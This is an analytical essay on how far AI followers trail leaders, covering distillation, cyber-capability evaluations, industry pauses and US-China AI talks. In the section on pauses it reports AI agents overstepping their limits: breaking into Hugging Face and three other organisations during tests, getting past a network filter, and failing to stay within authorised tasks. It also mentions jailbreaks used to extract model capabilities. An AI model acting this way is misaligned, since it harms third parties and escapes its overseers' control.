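Distillation originally meant training the follower's model to reproduce the probabilities that the leader's model gave to every possible next word. If the leader's model gave "rises" a 60 per cent chance and "grows" 30 per cent, the follower's model learned to treat both words as reasonable. An outside customer usually sees only the chosen word, so a model trained on those answers learns less from each one.

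Distillation can be cheap. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600 in total. The result, Alpaca, followed simple instructions much as OpenAI's model did. But *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained this way mostly copied the original's style and hardly improved on tasks that the examples did not cover.

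Imitation has worked better for reasoning, where the follower can copy each step of a solution. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's answers, starting from models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. These were their scores on a school mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and a test of advanced science (GPQA):

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
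| DeepSeek R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Copy with 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Copy with 7 billion weights | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Copy with 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest copy kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost more than half of it on the other two tests, so MATH alone overstates how much of R1's ability it retained. DeepSeek also trained Alibaba's 32-billion-weight model by trial and error, without R1's answers, and it scored 47 per cent on AIME. The copy trained from the same model on R1's answers scored 72.6 per cent, much closer to R1, so distillation clearly transferred something that the model had not learned by trial and error.

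Epoch AI thinks that distillation can make a follower's computing power go several times further, though probably not ten times. If it made each unit go three times as far, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about 3.3-fold. The follower would still have to do some reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well about many subjects. Epoch admits that the evidence is patchy. Some of it comes from developers distilling their own models, to which they have far more access than a rival would.

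### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in February 2026, a year after making a similar charge. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models. Anthropic said the three had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would look much less suspicious than millions from one customer. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is common and legitimate, and that developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objected to rivals extracting Claude's capabilities in breach of its terms of service and its ban on access from certain regions.

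The White House made the accusation official on 23 April in a memo from the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mostly in China. He said these entities used proxy accounts to avoid detection and used jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) to extract information (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

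Kratsios said that foreign developers' copies could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He complained that these developers could still sell products that seemed comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and could remove the safeguards, as ASIS International reports.

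The three companies that Anthropic accused had not replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. DeepSeek had answered the earlier charge when Nature published its paper on R1 in September 2025. It said it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that the web pages it used to train the underlying model might have included text those models had written. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls and attributes it to American unease about China's progress, particularly its open models.

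The accusers compete with the accused, and outsiders cannot check the account records. Even if Anthropic counted the messages correctly, we can't tell from their number how much they improved the Chinese models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, while about 4 billion can be enough to distil R1, so the amount was probably large enough to matter. But distillation can't explain everything these companies have achieved, since DeepSeek also invented methods that other developers now use.

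### How far behind followers are

In 2026 the best open models, whose weights can be downloaded, are mostly Chinese, and the leading closed models are American. By Epoch AI's measure, open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model had not been clearly better on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

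The best models gain about 15 points a year on this index, so four months of progress equals about 5 points, roughly the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 of November 2025 and Opus 4.6 of February 2026. But Epoch also measured the gap in points directly, and it averaged 8. The results differ partly because the four-month estimate counted an open model as having caught up if it had only a 5 per cent chance, given the uncertainty in the scores, of being better than the older closed one. If the open model had to have the higher score, the average lag was six months, or about 7.5 points.

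Chinese models as a group, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to another analysis by Epoch AI. The lag ranged from four to fourteen months.

Tests of hacking ability also put the best open models several months behind closed models. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models on short tasks that each require a particular skill and on longer attacks against simulated networks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated attacks it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier on the short tasks but did worse on the simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, AISI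 measured a gap of six to ten months.

The later figures do not show the gap continuing to narrow. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities in October 2026, and open models about seven months behind on a test that involves working out how to assemble furniture from photographs. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but was far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in a web browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

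The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain Kimi K3's weakness. This could be because the leaders' public models refuse many requests for help with hacking, which leaves a follower with fewer good answers to copy.

A model that is months behind the leader can still be dangerous. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, because nobody can withdraw open weights after their release and users can often remove the safeguards. AISI also estimated that one long simulated attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at the developer's advertised prices, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

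### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave only selected organisations access to it, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. AISI tested an early version on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". To take over the network, a model must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

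AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. The network had no human defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that it could break into a well-defended company.

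OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had also completed the network attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. On that result alone, Anthropic's lead had lasted just over two weeks. But the same post reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version was also the first model to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

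Ten attempts are too few to rank the models confidently. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Two models with the same true success rate of 45 per cent would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks and finds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was very close to the early version of Mythos Preview but well behind the version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. The April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. GPT-5.5 was therefore four or five months of ordinary progress behind the April version, although it came out only sixteen days later. The 90 per cent ranges for these leads over the trend are wide, at three to thirteen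 months for Mythos Preview and one to five for GPT-5.5.

Mythos Preview's lead was mainly in exploiting flaws once someone had found them. Epoch is less sure that it was much better at finding them. Organisations with access to it reported many more serious flaws than usual in April and May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of use, so they may simply have searched harder. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had reportedly already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

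### What a short lag can show

OpenAI could not have started GPT-5.5 in response to the announcement of Mythos Preview. If a training run alone takes about three months, the work must have begun before April. OpenAI could hardly have copied Mythos Preview in sixteen days, especially since Anthropic had restricted access. Both companies' models were already improving at cyber tasks. In February, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 were among the best models on AISI's short tasks, and AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task the leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months.

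Pakistan was similarly able to test nuclear weapons seventeen days after India in 1998 because it had done most of the work years before. The announcement of Mythos Preview could still have affected when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 or how it presented the model. Finding out would require OpenAI's release plans from before 7 April. Even if OpenAI's staff had heard about Mythos Preview before the public did, a few weeks' notice would not have been enough to build a new model.

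The same comparison of dates is possible for the earlier cases:

| Lead | Became visible | Follower's equivalent | Lag | Follower's earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Gopher, trained by December 2020 | 7 months | Unclear |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Bard, March 2023 | Under 4 months | LaMDA, shown in May 2021 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Meta's Llama-3-405B, July 2024 | 16 months | LLaMA, February 2023 |
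| o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Reinforcement learning for mathematics, February 2024 |
| Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 16 days | Training under way |

In four of the five cases, the follower had begun related work before the lead became visible. Meta took sixteen months to match GPT-4 but had released LLaMA shortly before GPT-4 appeared, so a long lag doesn't prove that the lead prompted the follower to start. The Chinese companies that Lambert mentions are better evidence that a visible success can start a programme, because they began after DeepSeek had shown what a Chinese company could do. However, cheaper computing or new investment could also have encouraged them.

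### Why benchmarks can mislead

Published scores may make followers look closer than they are. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and open models tend to do worse on tests their developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. If that held for Epoch's four-month figure, the real lag would be nearly eight months.

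Scores also bunch together when a test becomes too easy. If one model can solve 96 per cent of the problems and another 99 per cent, the test can't show how they would do on harder ones. This was another reason Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked alike at first. Harder tests released later separated them more clearly.

Tests can also underestimate open models. Researchers who want to keep their test questions private often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured service can make a model perform worse than it should. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models it tested, because it did not try to get their best performance. It also had only a few simulated networks, and a model with the hacking skills can still fail on them because it loses track of a long plan.

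A lag of a few months can correspond to a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index in June 2026, matching a former leader, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, nine points higher.

Neither measure necessarily shows how useful a model is in practice. DeepSeek's R1 did well on tests, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with it. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. If they are right, followers have gained more since early 2025 than the lag in months suggests, because customers can now rely on the followers' models.

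### Models that outsiders cannot test

The most capable models may not appear in these comparisons. Epoch can score only models with enough public results, and leading developers sometimes keep their best models private for safety or commercial reasons. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a follower finishes an equally good one in September and releases it immediately. The public would see a lag of two months, but the follower was eight months behind. Private use can therefore hide a lead, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that deploy late.

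Followers can also hide their progress. DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, a year after training it, and in the meantime OpenAI's lead looked larger than it was.

A restricted release also makes distillation harder, because followers cannot query the model as ordinary customers. In April 2026, Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview, but most of Anthropic's rivals could not. Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's claims, the partners' reports and a few independent tests. AISI had early access, but even its first published results were for a weaker version than the one the partners were using.

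## What governments and AI companies decided when a lead became visible

Governments and AI companies often have to respond to a rival's lead before anyone has measured it properly. Some have accelerated their own work, while others have tried denial, which means keeping chips, models or knowledge away from the rival. A few have slowed down. As with missiles and bombs, the dates of these decisions help to check whether a rival's lead prompted them.

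### AlphaGo and China's plan for 2030

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game invented in China. In May 2017 it beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Two months later China's State Council published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee has called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment".

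Like the American satellite project, the Chinese AI programme began before the shock. The State Council listed AI among eleven priorities for its internet policy in July 2015, before AlphaGo beat any professional player. In May 2016 the government issued a three-year plan for the AI industry. Ke Jie's defeat can hardly have caused the 2017 plan, because two months is very little time to write a national strategy. Lee Sedol's defeat came early enough to influence the plan and may well have made officials more ambitious. They had other reasons too, including the reports on AI that the Obama administration published in October 2016.

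Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American fear of losing to China back to the plan's publication. The plan only set targets and China was still behind, so the Americans were reacting to a forecast, as they had with Soviet missiles, whereas China had reacted to a program that had already beaten the best human players.

### DeepSeek and the American response

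DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump began his second term. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. R1 roughly equalled a model that OpenAI had shown four months earlier, so China was still behind. Americans were alarmed because the gap was smaller than they had thought.

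Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on the day R1 was released. R1 cannot have been the reason, because the Republican Party had promised the previous July to repeal the order. The day after R1's release, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, but work on the first site had begun in 2024. R1 mainly gave a new argument to people who already wanted more building and fewer rules.

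In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed that decision in the summer, and in December it agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026) attributes the easing partly to lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

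### Did companies sell the race?

Transformer argues that American technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China because it helped them avoid regulation and win contracts. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that limits on facial recognition could leave American firms behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

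These facts establish a motive, but they don't prove that lobbying changed the spending. The Pentagon might have wanted more AI anyway, as armed forces usually do when a technology improves. The companies' interests also conflicted, and officials used the same belief about a rival to support quite different policies. Biden's officials cited the race to justify restricting chip exports, which cost Nvidia sales, while Trump's cited it to justify deregulation.

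Companies also had help spreading the idea. Transformer names RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology among the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy. It discloses that its own main funder, the foundation once called Open Philanthropy, had funded both.

### Keeping chips from China

In October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The United States was still ahead, but a commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, later a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, had warned in 2021 that China might overtake it and had recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment. In September 2022, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the country needed as large a lead as possible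 in the most important technologies.

Tarun Chhabra, one of the officials behind the controls, later joined Anthropic and testified to the Senate on its behalf. Chhabra (2025) complained that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough, and called access to chips and chip-making tools the most significant factor the United States could control. Anthropic developed the argument in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, which said the main task was to avoid wasting an advantage democracies already had.

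The controls have continued to tighten in some places and loosen in others. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, where they had been renting computing power. China can still buy the H200 under licence, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says it has ordered few because it is trying to build its own chip industry. He thinks Chinese chips are "many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If he is right about the motive, the controls have slowed China's AI companies but also encouraged China to match the United States in chips.

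Trying to widen the lead can also look aggressive to the country that is behind. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for discussing the rivalry with China without considering the security dilemma. Americans may see the chip controls as a defence against a future Chinese threat, but a Chinese official sees a stronger rival trying to keep his country weak.

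### Keeping models from rivals

AI companies also restrict access to their models in response to followers who are catching up. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. To make distillation harder, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its measures had cut the data distillers obtained by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expected distillers to find ways round the measures.

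Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders time to repair their software. The restriction would have made sense even if no other company had been close to matching the model.

### Pauses after accidents

A company can also weaken a safety promise when a rival is close. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy on the safeguards its models need. It had previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is unusually direct evidence that the size of a lead affected a company's policy, because Anthropic put the condition in writing.

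AI companies did pause several times later that year, mostly because their own systems had misbehaved. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's first pause, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes Anthropic's.

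| Announced or reported in 2026 | Decision | Immediate reason |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has paused riskier training for several weeks | Safety and security problems, including the three break-ins |
| About 25 September | OpenAI pauses most other work with its most capable models | An agent that got past a network filter on 20 September |
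| 28 September | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

(The Associated Press connected OpenAI's September pause to earlier incidents in which its agents had probed American government websites.)

The first four decisions are weak evidence of how companies respond to a visible gap, because a company whose agents attack strangers has reason to stop them even if it has no competitors. A rival might still have affected how long each pause lasted, but only the companies' internal discussions could show that.

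Competitors did not stop when OpenAI paused in September. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The models must have been in preparation before the pause, so Google was probably not exploiting it. OpenAI soon resumed releases, and Astra 6.2 and another new model were out by late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

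### Amodei's change of mind

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei said that AI companies could not slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed there that society needed AI to develop more slowly and said this would take some coordination.

Eight months later, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), whose title echoed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was that he thought a more capable swarm than the one that attacked Hugging Face could, within six to twelve months, take over computers across the whole internet.

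He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where competition law stands in the way.
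3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei said that pausing had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

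Both of his reasons for slowing were about danger, not a change in the gap with China. In his argument, the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down, but it also made a slowdown seem possible to him.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Trump rejected the idea, saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

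Other critics asked who would gain from a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doesn't think AI companies should regulate themselves. Even if Anthropic is sincere, its rivals could see a slowdown as a way to preserve the leader's advantage, which is how the Germans saw Churchill's naval holiday.

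thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the company's whole strategy. Anthropic stays near the front partly so that other companies will copy its safety practices. But by doing so it also encourages them to race towards more powerful AI, and thezvi thinks the practices they copy are still inadequate.

### A delay without an accident

Anthropic's decision in November is a better test of voluntary restraint. Amodei announced it alongside *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed five principles for legislation. Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said it would wait longer if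 it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also suspended the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, it could lose almost half its lead. It could lose much less if staff used the time to prepare a more efficient training run.

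Anthropic also barred any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for its first 14 days, except on safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. The two periods roughly indicate how long a delay the company thinks it can accept alone and how long it would accept if its competitors had to follow the same rule. However, an American law would not bind a Chinese developer.

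### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments were discussing AI before the events of 2026. They held their first official meeting on the subject in Switzerland in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the November meeting, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*, a Vietnamese report.

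Talks on AI between China and the United States resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said the latest round included the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The Americans had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

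Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. It called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

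The White House did not define "incident". It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's foreign ministry was warmer, calling it an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

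Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said both governments expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries but said they should have "no illusions" about their differences (speech summarised in Head Topics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). Six days later the Commerce Department announced its new chip restrictions, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

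### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" and that a human should always be involved. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", as Frudd reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). But in a speech during the same trip, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.

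Beijing's account was more general. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. VOA reports that no written statement issued after the talks included the understanding.

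The agreement Bessent described covers more than the 2024 pledge but rests on much weaker evidence. Xi may have agreed to it in private, or Bessent may have made a general remark about human control sound more specific. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed nine days after the meeting that neither government had explained what counts as a major action or how it would check compliance. An officer might approve a whole operation or each strike, and both would count as human involvement in some sense.

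Checking compliance would be hard even with clear definitions. Satellites could count missile silos in 1972, but they cannot show whether a person or a program chose a target. Each government would have to rely on the other's word or on spies. The promise might still hold if generals on both sides distrust AI enough to want a human involved, just as the United States kept its promise on biological weapons because it had little use for them.

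By early December the dialogue had produced little in public beyond what Bessent described. Contact between the two countries' armed forces had grown. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe military encounters. They were also making slow progress on a memorandum to prevent accidents. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days for the fourth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

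Neither government has agreed to build weaker AI, so the talks do not affect the American lead. Bessent said the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead. A gap between rivals is a smaller obstacle to this kind of agreement, as it was to the test ban of 1963, because the follower does not have to accept a permanent disadvantage.

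### How much time a lead buys

Amodei claims that a lead makes it possible to slow down but limits how much. If democracies slow down by more than their lead, he writes, Chinese projects will pull ahead. The simplest way to test this is to assume that the follower keeps going at full speed whatever the leader does.

If a leader is L months of normal progress ahead and slows to a fraction s of normal speed while its follower continues at normal speed, the gap shrinks by 1 − s months each month, and the follower draws level after L/(1 − s) months. For example, a leader that is four months ahead and slows to half speed is level with its follower after eight months. In that time the leader makes four months of normal progress, so safety researchers gain four months.

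| Lead | Leader's speed | Follower draws level after | Time gained for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Stopped | 4 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | Half | 8 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | Three-quarters | 16 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | Half | 14 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | Half | 24 months | 12 months |

A leading developer that slows down gains time equal to its lead. Slowing gradually spreads that time over a longer period but does not add to it. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so they could gain at most about a year before China caught up. He hopes for a year or two, but a second year would require the United States to widen its lead or China to slow down too. This is why he supports both chip controls and talks with China.

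The follower's next move also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a follower may race to catch up and then keep pace with the leader, so the leader being caught can be part of a successful arrangement. Amodei assumes that China would continue at full speed and take the lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

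In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sides with Trump. If whoever wins AI really wins everything, no amount of slowing is safe, because even a small chance of losing the lead is too much.

### How far ahead is far enough?

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, doubts that Americans would ever consider their lead large enough. Several people she met on a trip to Washington told her that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead it needed to be, nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from their policies that they would always prefer a larger lead.

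She thinks the difficulty is psychological. Tests have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet many Americans say that China is catching up or winning. They point to its engineers, its data or its electricity supply. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is of little use to an AI company without advanced chips. Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

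Sullivan's wish for "as large a lead as possible" supports her, and Amodei uses almost the same phrase about democracies. Bessent thinks China is many years behind in chips but still wants tighter restrictions. If developers tried to widen the lead by having AI improve itself faster, they would also create the danger that made Amodei want to slow down.

Some of the anxiety is reasonable. Published scores cover only the models that outsiders can test, and the American officials surprised by DeepSeek had seen how quickly an estimate of a rival can change. Qian's argument identifies a weakness in the proposal, which is that a government can always postpone the decision to slow down unless it settles in advance how large a lead would let it do so. The argument does not prove that no lead could ever be enough, because nobody in power has yet named a figure and then reached it.

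### A follower that slows with the leader

The arithmetic above may be too pessimistic, because followers depend partly on the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind another to meet less wind. These developers distil American models, use methods others have already proved, and can wait for training data to become cheaper. If the leader slows down, the follower has less to copy and should slow down as well.

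The leading American developers have about sixteen times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. IFP, an American think tank, calculates that this should put them about 13 months ahead. It thinks distillation lets the Chinese developers make up roughly half of that lead, which leaves a gap close to the six or seven months that researchers observe. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat without an agreement and still stay in front.

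Suppose American developers have a seven-month lead and slow to half speed. Chinese developers would catch up in 14 months if they kept the full benefit of copying until they drew level, or in 26 months if they had to close a 13-month gap entirely through their own work. The real figure would probably be between the two, because a follower that is close behind has less to learn from the leader but can still study the models it has already seen.

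IFP's estimate relies on a few experiments, such as DeepSeek's own distillation of R1. Followers would also keep getting some help during a slowdown, because engineers change jobs and spies can steal unreleased research. American developers might lose the most ground in writing software, where Chinese models seem closest to American ones. That skill also matters most for hacking and building better AI.

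ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would make companies hold back finished models for another six months of safety testing. Chinese developers would then wait six months longer for each new model to copy, so the gap might stay the same or grow. But capabilities would keep advancing inside the American companies, where models can do harm before their release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Longer delays would also make it easier for each company to race in secret.

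Denial and pacing conflict more than Amodei suggests. If American companies completely stopped followers from distilling their models, their lead might grow from seven months to 13. But a follower that no longer learned from the leader would have no reason to slow down when the leader did. The United States would have a longer lead but less influence over how fast the follower moves.

### Rivals at home

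An American AI company's nearest rival is usually another American company. Anthropic might be able to delay a model by six weeks without losing ground to China and still lose customers to Google. Export controls and talks between Trump and Xi don't help with that. The companies would have to slow down together, and each would need to know that the others had done so.

In November OpenAI published figures on how its pretraining had improved over time, measured by how well its models predict text. It called on other companies to do the same and proposed the measure as a basis for pacing. Such figures would show how fast a company's models were improving as well as how capable its latest model was, if the company reported them honestly and promptly.

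But they would cover only part of the work. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing fell from 67 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent by late 2026. Over the same period, the share for later training, in which models practise tasks and learn from the results, rose from about 5 to 55 per cent. A company could report slow progress in pretraining while its models improved rapidly in later training. An evaluator with access to the whole company would have a better chance of noticing this.
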